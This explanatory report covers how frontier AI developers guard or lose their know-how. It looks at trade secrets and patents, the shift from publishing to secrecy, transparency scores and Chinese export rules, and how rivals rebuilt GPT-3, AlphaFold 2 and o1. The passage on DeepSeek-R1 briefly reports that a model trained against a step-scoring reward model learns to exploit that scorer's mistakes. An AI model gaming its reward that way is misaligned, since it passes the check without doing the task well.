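# Can a firm keep its AI knowledge to itself, and who leads frontier AI if it cannot?

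## What AI intellectual property consists of and why its containment matters

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. To make one, a developer runs a learning program over enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks, and the program adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Developers can mostly buy the computing power (compute) this takes, but they also need to know how to use it well, and much of that knowledge is not for sale.

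AI intellectual property, or AI IP, is whatever a developer knows or owns that helps it build a model. Lawyers use "intellectual property" more narrowly, for rights that a court will enforce. Containment means keeping AI IP inside the firm that made it long enough to give that firm an advantage. When containment fails, a capability spreads from the first developer that has it to others, a process called diffusion.

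An early lead can last if a firm keeps its knowledge to itself. If that knowledge leaks, rivals catch up, and then either several developers lead together or leadership comes to depend on something that cannot leak, such as ownership of the largest data centres. There are three candidates to lead frontier AI: a single firm, a coordinated cluster of a few firms that agree to share knowledge or rules, or a distributed community of academics and open developers who publish their models and methods for anyone to use.

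### Six things a developer might want to keep

AI IP comes in several forms, and each has its own way out of the building.

| Part | What it is | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | A thief or insider copies the files, or the firm publishes them |
| Training code | The software that runs the training | Someone copies it, or a former engineer writes something similar elsewhere |
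| Methods | Model designs, training recipes, ways to get more from the same compute | Staff publish them, or rivals work them out independently |
| Data and training tasks | Text, images, and exercises for the model to practise on | A supplier sells similar material to a rival, or the rival trains on the model's outputs (distillation) |
| Staff know-how | Judgement about what to try, and memory of what failed | People change employers |
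| Bare knowledge that something works | The fact that a given ability is within reach | The firm shows the product to the public |

A rival gains different things from each of the six parts. With the weights and enough hardware, it can run the model that same week, but the weights alone do not explain how to build the next one. A researcher who changes jobs brings no model but may still save the new employer months of failed experiments. Knowing that something works spares every rival the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible, and a firm with customers cannot keep that knowledge secret, though it may seem the least valuable of the six. Containment can therefore hold for one part and fail for another, and a firm with well-guarded weights may still be losing its methods as researchers leave.

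### What the law protects

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a fixed period, and in exchange the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the idea behind it, so a rival may write its own version. It fits model weights poorly because no person wrote them. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable, not generally known and reasonably guarded. It punishes theft and breach of confidence but allows a rival to make the same discovery independently. Contracts bind only those who accept them, such as an employee who promises confidentiality or a customer who promises not to train a competing model on the outputs.

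Unlike secrecy, a patent still protects a firm when somebody else discovers the same invention, as *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out. That should appeal to AI developers, since several of them often work on the same idea at once. But the economist David Teece observed in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a well-known 1986 paper, that rivals can invent around many patents at modest cost, and that patents are especially weak for process innovations, meaning new ways of making products rather than new products. A training method is a process, and because customers see only the finished model, a patent holder would struggle even to find out that a rival was infringing.

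According to Teece, trade secrecy works only where a firm can sell a product openly without revealing how it is made. A model that customers use over the internet meets that condition fairly well, and much better than an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

In practice developers mixed these tools. *Who owns AI* (2020), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, described how each company had to decide whether to patent its techniques and whether to open-source its models or keep them as trade secrets. At that time, top developers commonly accumulated patents while sharing research freely. These practices can be compatible, depending on what the patents are for. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) found that in the mid-1990s, firms making complex products such as semiconductors often used patents to force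 rivals into negotiations and to ward off lawsuits. A firm that holds patents for these purposes can publish the science behind them without much loss.

### Four ideas from the economics of innovation

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave economists their standard treatment of information as something to buy and sell. Suppose one developer offers to sell another a better training method. The buyer needs the details to judge what the method is worth, but once it has them, it has no reason to pay. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, states the paradox formally: demand for undisclosed information is undefined. An owner who cannot sell knowledge safely has a strong reason to keep it secret and use it in-house.

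Leppälä also thinks the paradox is overstated, because a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant and is uncertain only about whether the seller has it and will hand it over honestly. This reply fits AI fairly well. A developer can show that its model solves a hard problem without revealing how, which establishes relevance and removes most of the doubt about the seller. But everyone sees the demonstration, including rivals who don't intend to buy, and they learn that the problem can be solved.

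Teece asked who profits when imitation is easy. Teece distinguished "tight" conditions, where technology is relatively easy to protect, from "loose" ones, where protection is almost impossible. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is tightly protected, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best allocation of resources, is hard to protect because anyone who reads it can use it. Tight protection is the exception. Where protection is loose, the profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets needed to turn an idea into a business, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. Some of these assets are generic and easy to rent, but others are specialised to the innovation, and an inventor who lacks those is likely to lose profits to the firms that control them.

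The standard example is the CAT scanner, which assembles X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. The British company EMI, better known for phonograph records, developed it and introduced it to the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth it had left the business to later entrants.

For a frontier developer, the complementary assets would include data centres, chip supplies and existing customers. If Teece's reasoning carries over, a leak of AI IP moves the advantage to whoever owns the most assets that cannot leak, which may or may not be the firm that had the idea. The analogy is imperfect because Teece was explaining who makes money, and a firm can lead in technique while losing the market, or the reverse.

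Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Teece noted that written knowledge is easier to transmit, and so more exposed to espionage, while tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless someone who has it can demonstrate it. This makes stolen documents less valuable and conversations more valuable. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, found that much engineering know-how is so specialised that nobody publishes it. An engineer who lacks it must either develop it, which is slow and expensive, or ask another specialist, and the specialists most likely to know often work for a competitor.

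A leak helps some firms more than others because firms differ in absorptive capacity, the ability to use what others discover. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews evidence that firms and countries with relatively large research budgets tend to be quick to adopt technology developed elsewhere. Mansfield argued that firms carry out research and development (R&D) to respond quickly to rivals and improve on their results, as well as to invent. A training method posted on a public website could therefore be of immediate use only to the few organisations with the staff and hardware to try it.

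### How well firms in other industries kept their secrets

Before 1985 nobody had systematically measured how fast industrial technology leaks. Mansfield then collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year.

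How much a year of secrecy is worth depends on the industry. It gives almost no protection to a steelmaker, whose plant runs for decades, but would be worth a great deal to an AI company that releases several models a year. Whether AI companies can keep their knowledge secret for anywhere near that long is an open question.

Knowing how a product works also doesn't mean a firm can make it. In a separate study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, Mansfield and colleagues measured the cost of legal imitation, from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long, but for about half of the products the cost ratio was below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For roughly one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original innovation.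 In many of those cases, patents did not reveal the superior know-how that the innovator had built up through long experience with related products.

Patents did little to prevent imitation. They raised its cost by a median of 11 percent, and competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Drugs were the exception, with a median increase of about 30 percent. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

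Mansfield also expected industries whose products are cheap and easy to copy to be less concentrated, with more firms sharing the market, and the limited data available supported this. Still, in coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to start using an important new technique. That figure measures how long the slowest major firm took, while a leader worries about the fastest, so it does not contradict the one-year leak.

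A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to scientific papers and found that the most common lag between one firm's science and its use by another was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. These lags are probably longer than the leaks themselves took, because the citing firm has to do its own work and write it up first. The more useful result is that science, which researchers compete to publish, spread between firms about 50 percent faster than technology.

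In a 1994 survey by Cohen and colleagues, managers at 1,478 R&D laboratories in American manufacturing estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. The averages were as follows.

| Form of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being first) | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 45.6% | 43.0% |
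| Complementary sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal means | 20.7% | 15.4% |

For processes, the category closest to AI training methods, secrecy rated clearly highest and patents rated less than half as high. Semiconductor makers gave secrecy 57.5 percent and patents 23.3 percent. Managers' most frequently cited reason for not patenting was that competitors could legally invent around a patent, and 24 percent said their most important reason was the information a patent discloses. A communications equipment manufacturer also told the researchers that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap."

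Reliance on secrecy had also grown. In a comparable 1983 Yale survey, secrecy ranked first or second for protecting new products in none of the 33 industries common to both surveys. By 1994 it ranked first or second in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues said they did not know why.

These numbers are limited evidence about AI. The respondents made physical goods, and the percentages count innovations without weighting them by value, so a mechanism that protected one innovation in ten might have protected most of a firm's profit. The survey shows that firms rarely relied on secrecy alone. Cohen and colleagues found that being first and having strong manufacturing and sales formed one cluster of protections, largely separate from secrecy and from patents, so a firm could profit from an invention its competitors already understood.

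### The question as it stood in 2018

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the same issue for AI when most of the basic science was still public. Researchers published because they wanted recognition and because the field had a strong ethos of openness. The work that companies did in private tended to apply existing techniques. Dafoe thought this openness could plausibly change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or even economic asset.

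Several of the questions in Dafoe's agenda concern containment. He asked whether firms could patent AI innovations, and to what extent they were doing so or holding them as trade secrets. He also asked whether a leading team could keep its lead by closing off its research, how confident it could be about its rivals' performance, and whether it would matter if the team were a state or had a state's close support. Another question was what alliances between leading groups might help them stay ahead. Dafoe listed the likely inputs to progress as compute, talent, data, insight and money, only some of which can leak.

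Dafoe saw a safety reason for containment. Developers in a close race may cut corners on safety, while a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. If that is right, Dafoe reasoned, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. Dafoe's agenda cites a paper from the year before in which Nick Bostrom examined the benefits and drawbacks of openness. The argument for containment depends on the premise that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. Dafoe called this premise plausible and important, but listed it among the things researchers still had to check.

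## How publication norms moved from openness to secrecy, and what that changed

Until about 2020 the companies that led AI research published much of their work. In 2017 a team at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. Within a year OpenAI had used that design to build its first GPT model.

Companies had commercial reasons to publish. The people they wanted to hire came from universities, where careers depend on published papers, and many would have turned down a job that didn't let them publish. Results are also more convincing when outsiders can repeat them. And when other researchers test a published method, find its faults and extend it, the company that published it can learn from their papers.

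Some firms published in order to sell something else. The chipmaker Nvidia released the code for training its Megatron language model but kept the weights. The code raised demand for Nvidia's chips, its complementary asset in Teece's terms, by encouraging people to train models on them. If Nvidia had also released the weights, some of those people would not have needed to train a model at all.

These reasons weaken once the research is itself the product.

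### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019. It described the design in a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released the larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had trained a similar model and kept to OpenAI's timetable out of respect for its colleagues there, though it disagreed about the risk. But in October, before the full GPT-2 was out, Google published the weights of T5, a model seven times as large.

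In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on how it had trained GPT-3, but it kept the model's weights private and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Other developers mostly did the same, describing their training methods but withholding the weights. Of nine models of this kind that had appeared by 2022, nearly all came with an account of the design and training settings, but five came without the training code. No developer seems to have let outsiders download the weights of such a model until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, partly in protest at other developers' restrictions.

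The motives for holding models back were ethical as well as commercial. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, called ethical concerns "the single most important reason" and said that managers there were genuinely worried about misuse.

In March 2023 OpenAI also stopped publishing how it built its models. Its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that competition weighed more heavily than safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, so it now had a mass-market product and rivals who could read its papers. In 2024 it also hid the raw reasoning traces of its o1 model from customers.

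### What a published detail is worth to a rival

Some disclosures would help a developer trying to match GPT-3 far more than others. The table gives rough estimates from 2022 of the savings for EleutherAI, a group made up largely of part-time volunteers, and for Meta. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Detail | What it spares a rival | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| The result itself | The risk of paying for something impossible | No estimate |
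| Design and hyperparameters | Trial runs to find good settings | 8% of the compute (1–20%), or about $440,000 |
| Training code | Writing and debugging the software | Two months for EleutherAI (one to six); two weeks for Meta (one to six) |
| Data, and code to clean it | Collecting text and removing duplicates | Four weeks for EleutherAI (one to ten) |
| Weights | The whole training run, for someone who only wants to use the model | Little for a developer building a better model |
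| Failed experiments | Repeating them | No estimate |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as how strongly the model adjusts its weights at each step. A bad choice can ruin an expensive run, so developers try many settings on smaller models first. EleutherAI lacked the resources for such a search for its 20-billion-weight model and based its settings on those in the GPT-3 paper, which may have saved it about two weeks.

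All of these figures are informed guesses. The 8 percent, for example, comes from guessing that a developer spends 16 percent of a project's compute on finding good settings, then halving that because published settings for similar models would have made part of the search unnecessary. A frontier model now goes through more stages of training than GPT-3 did, so these figures probably understate what its recipe is worth.

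The gap between EleutherAI and Meta is more informative than the exact figures. Published code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta, because Meta had experienced engineers who could write their own. The same 2022 analysis estimated that code published after a long delay would save the leading laboratories no more than a month, since they already had private codebases. Old code mainly helps newcomers, while a leader quickly loses the most by publishing something that is new even to other leaders.

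Failed experiments may be the most valuable entry in the table. The research group Epoch AI found in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy published ideas, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A paper usually describes only the version that worked, so its readers repeat many of the failed experiments. However, Meta released the logbook of its OPT-175B training run, including the crashes, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described two failed approaches in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1.

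### DeepMind and Meta close up

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a stronger academic tradition than OpenAI and took longer to restrict its papers. The *Financial Times* reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Investors had been complaining that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, which had used a design that Google published.

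If a rival learns of a method only from the paper and then needs three months to train a model with it, Epoch AI's illustrative figure, immediate publication leaves the inventor three months ahead. The six-month embargo extends that lead to nine months. The lead would be shorter if the rival worked out the method sooner or hired someone who knew it.

Staff at DeepMind's London offices have since objected to restrictions on speech as well as papers, including legally binding terms that limit what they can tell the public about AI, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

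Meta's retreat was more conspicuous because it had publicly argued for openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", that outside scrutiny makes models safer and that a broad community would improve Meta's models. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its competitors, did not rely on selling access to AI for its income. Reports followed that Meta was discussing whether to abandon Behemoth, the largest model of its open-weight Llama 4 family, in favour of a closed one, and then that its next model, Avocado, would be closed. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in April 2026 that it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. A leader gives up little by releasing weights later, because by then they have lost much of their competitive value.

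### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academics at Stanford and other universities, is the main attempt to measure how open AI companies are. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to their policies on use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most open to being the two least open by 2025.

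Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in how the index was compiled. The 2025 edition added new indicators, and the project's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), acknowledges that the edition made several others harder to satisfy. It also included low scorers such as xAI for the first time. Much of the 2024 rise came from asking companies to file reports, which several did not do the following year. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, whose overall score was high, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

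Differences in disclosure between topics are more informative about AI IP than the average scores. Companies readily publish test results on their models' capabilities and risks. They disclose least about training data and training compute, which a rival would most like to know about. Anthropic discloses almost everything that OpenAI does and some things that OpenAI does not, yet both are in a middle group that averages 36. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, but it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it does not compete to build the most capable model.

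A company that releases a model's weights does not necessarily disclose how it made the model. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30. Outsiders cannot rebuild these three companies' models from what the companies have disclosed, unlike the fully open models that some academic groups produce.

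### Why Chinese developers still publish

DeepSeek's technical reports are among the most useful that any company still publishes, although they mostly leave out the data. Its score is low partly because the Index also counts many things that have little to do with engineering, such as labour practices and effects on the economy. DeepSeek has published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and group relative policy optimisation, which reduces the computation needed to train a model by trial and error. In the second method, the model answers the same question several times and the training program rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others, so no second large model is needed to judge the answers.

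DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's policy of openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that a closed approach gives only temporary protection, and that DeepSeek's real advantage is its team and what the team learns. He also said that publishing earns respect and helps attract talent. Western laboratories used to make the same argument, when they were in roughly DeepSeek's position and had no mass market to defend.

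A follower also has less to lose from openness, because leading laboratories already know most of what it could reveal. It gains more from the attention, too, if few foreign customers have heard of it. A company short of chips struggles to serve many users, but if it releases the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's success with open models also encouraged imitation. After R1 came out, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

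Chinese companies could still become less open once they have a lead to protect. Alibaba has already shown signs of moving towards closed releases. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change might come from Beijing as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

### China's draft export controls

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November.

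A ban would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, for example, while AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. In an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) describe how the ministry would treat different ways of taking restricted AI technology abroad.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sharing technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
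| Releasing new technology as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases granted on filing |
| Serving foreign users through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Running the model abroad in the company's own cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Installing the model locally on other systems abroad | Ordinary licence |

The first row exempts any technology that is public by the time the final list appears, because a state cannot call back what its companies have published. This may give developers a reason to publish early. The second row keeps publication easy but requires companies to apply for a licence, and officials could later make approval less automatic without rewriting the whole system. API access stays unrestricted, although a rival abroad could train a model on the outputs.

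Training data may be the tighter constraint. The rules would ban the export of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The account also said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the interim registration and could keep releasing open-source models and licensing them overseas. Neither company had confirmed this when the story appeared.

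For now, Beijing is mostly collecting information. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of listed technology, including the recipient, the country and the intended use. But in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Such restrictions would shrink the main source of published frontier engineering, whatever the companies preferred.

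### What secrecy costs

The case for secrecy is that it denies rivals the savings described above. They must spend weeks or months, and some compute, finding a recipe for themselves. This delay matters most between companies that are already closely matched. Epoch AI argues that copied ideas cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute, so a small laboratory could not catch up even if it knew the secret. Google's embargo probably does more to hold back OpenAI and Anthropic, which could use a new method immediately.

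Critics reply that a secretive firm also slows itself down. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, and Semafor, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, said private research slows the exchange of ideas that had helped the field grow. This argument is plausible for the field as a whole but weaker for any single firm, because DeepMind's researchers can still read DeepSeek's papers while withholding their own. Each company bears only a small part of the damage from its own secrecy but is also harmed by the secrecy of others, so all of them can end up with less to read while none has an incentive to reopen first.

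Secrecy can also hurt the firm itself by making it harder to recruit. Fortune (2026) reported that the talent-data company Zeki found DeepMind losing ground to rivals in the competition for researchers at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and that Zeki's analysts suggested a connection. The connection is doubtful given where departing researchers went. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, and none of these is an obvious choice for someone who wants to publish training methods. If every leading employer is secretive, a researcher who dislikes secrecy can avoid it only by leaving frontier work, which most would rather not do.

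Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims about their models. *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, from Sherwood News, relayed researchers' claims that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Rivals could not have learned how to train a better model from either kind of paper. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the test questions will look better than it is, so it is harder for outsiders to tell who leads.

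Companies could in principle tell a regulator in confidence what they will not tell competitors, and disclosure is moving that way. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observed that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels, and argued that private disclosure alone cannot earn public trust. Private disclosure would at least allow some scrutiny without showing rivals how a model was built. But protecting that knowledge does not explain all of the secrecy. The Index found that companies were as reticent about how people use their models and how those models affect the economy as they were about data and compute.

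## How rivals rebuild results that were kept secret

A company that cannot read how a competitor built its model can try to work it out from what it already knows. Researchers at the leading companies read the same papers and meet the same problems at about the same time, so when one group has an idea, several others can often come up with it too.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are a good example. By the spring of 2024, published research showed that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to produce more of them, was decades old. DeepSeek had already published the version it later used to train R1. Outsiders mainly didn't know whether combining these methods on a large scale would work.

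News of a competitor's success assures a laboratory that an approach can work. A laboratory might have ten plausible ideas and enough compute to test two of them properly. Once a competitor shows that one of the ten works, the laboratory can put its compute into that one. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other runners broke soon afterwards.

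### GPT-3: seven months for one rival, 23 for another

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings in May 2020 but withheld the weights, data and training code. Ben Cottier traced how other developers produced similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities in 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself, in May 2022. Cottier's best guesses at the costs are below, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

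| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI had, whereas the imitators Mansfield studied spent 65 percent as much as the original innovators on average. But much of Meta's saving came from waiting. It used a newer Nvidia chip that can be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI used, and better public software had appeared in the meantime.

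DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they had not realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. DeepMind had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, and the news of GPT-3 sped up that work. For everyone else, the main obstacle was compute, followed by engineering expertise. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped rivals up the most, ahead of donated compute and free training software.

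Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on the benefits of scale, another developer would have found at least one of the results independently in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. The estimate is a guess, but it suggests that withholding both papers would have delayed rivals only modestly.

### AlphaFold 2: a near copy from a small academic team

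DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It far outperformed other programs in the CASP14 contest in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021. Until then, outsiders knew that the program compared related protein sequences, used the attention mechanism that transformers depend on, and went from sequences to a structure in one system. They did not know its exact design, what DeepMind had trained it to optimise, or the techniques that made the training work.

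A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, from that outline within about seven months. Training it took four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. By Epoch AI's estimate, this was about half the compute that AlphaFold 2 needed. Renting the chips would probably have cost around $100,000. RoseTTAFold was not quite as accurate, scoring about 80 percent to AlphaFold 2's 90 percent on a measure of how closely the predicted protein shapes match the real ones.

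DeepMind published its method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap without it.

The case is also weak evidence about language models, because RoseTTAFold used so little compute. Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model is about 70 times that amount, and he was 85 percent confident that no academic group had developed such a model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

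### o1: what OpenAI revealed, and what others guessed

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning traces, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 9 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI withheld the training data, how it had rewarded the model and the raw reasoning traces, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the traces.

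That was enough for many laboratories to start work, but it was consistent with several different methods. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a largely academic attempt that began as soon as o1 came out. They did not expect to match o1. In the first month they worked on a model that scores each step of a solution and on building trees of alternative steps. They also trained a model on solutions that included wrong turns and corrections. With only 327 examples, this beat ordinary training by about 8 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, and they believed they had found the most important part of o1's method.

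*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two similar techniques that DeepSeek tried and gave up. The first was scoring each step, but it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a given step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring model. The second was tree search, which had worked for the Go program AlphaGo but worked poorly here because text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures don't prove that these techniques cannot work. They do show that OpenAI's secrecy made its rivals spend time and compute finding out which of several sensible guesses was right.

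### How DeepSeek trained R1

A simpler method worked. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a large model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. It then trained the model with repeated rounds of group relative policy optimisation.

1. The training program gives the model a question with an answer that software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution or a programming task with tests.
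2. The model writes 16 attempts, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
3. The program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for using the required format. It does not judge the reasoning.
4. It gives each attempt a score, called the advantage: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

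Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's early trials on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no real improvement, and it saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion or more.

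After 10,400 rounds, the share of AIME problems that the model solved on a single try had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of these. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand tidied-up traces and ran reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, and retrained on both. A final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

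DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This well-known figure excludes the base model, which cost roughly $6 million, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*. It also excludes salaries and preparatory experiments, including a trial of the method on a model with 30 billion weights. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

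Several other developers also had reasoning models within months. R1 was unusual because DeepSeek published its training method, so later imitators no longer had to guess it.

### What a rival must supply for itself

To reproduce a secret result, a rival needs the idea, skilled engineers, compute for experiments, and a new training run. The idea is the hardest to protect once the product is on sale. Even if OpenAI had kept quiet about reinforcement learning, it could hardly have hidden that o1 worked through problems at length before answering, because customers had to wait.

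Engineering skill is easier to keep, but a rival can partly replace it with money, so hiding code and know-how makes imitation more expensive without preventing it. Rethink Priorities estimated what it would have taken to copy GPT-3 in 2022. With about $2 million for compute, a developer would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed it, because they could have afforded failed runs and inefficient training.

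Secrecy probably protects the results of experiments more than it protects anything else. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $4.3 million of its $6 million on compute other than the final training run, even though GPT-3's settings had been published. A rival that has only a product announcement has more to find out than Meta did.

Even a rival that knows everything must still carry out a new training run, and the leader uses that time to move on. How long the run takes depends on which stage of training the secret concerns. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, so the main reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total. If o1 had depended on a new base model design or on better data for training the base model, DeepSeek would have had to train another base model, at about 20 times the cost of the R1 stage. Secrets about the early stages of training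 should therefore stay valuable for longer after they leak than secrets about the later stages.

### Does quick replication mean there are no secrets?

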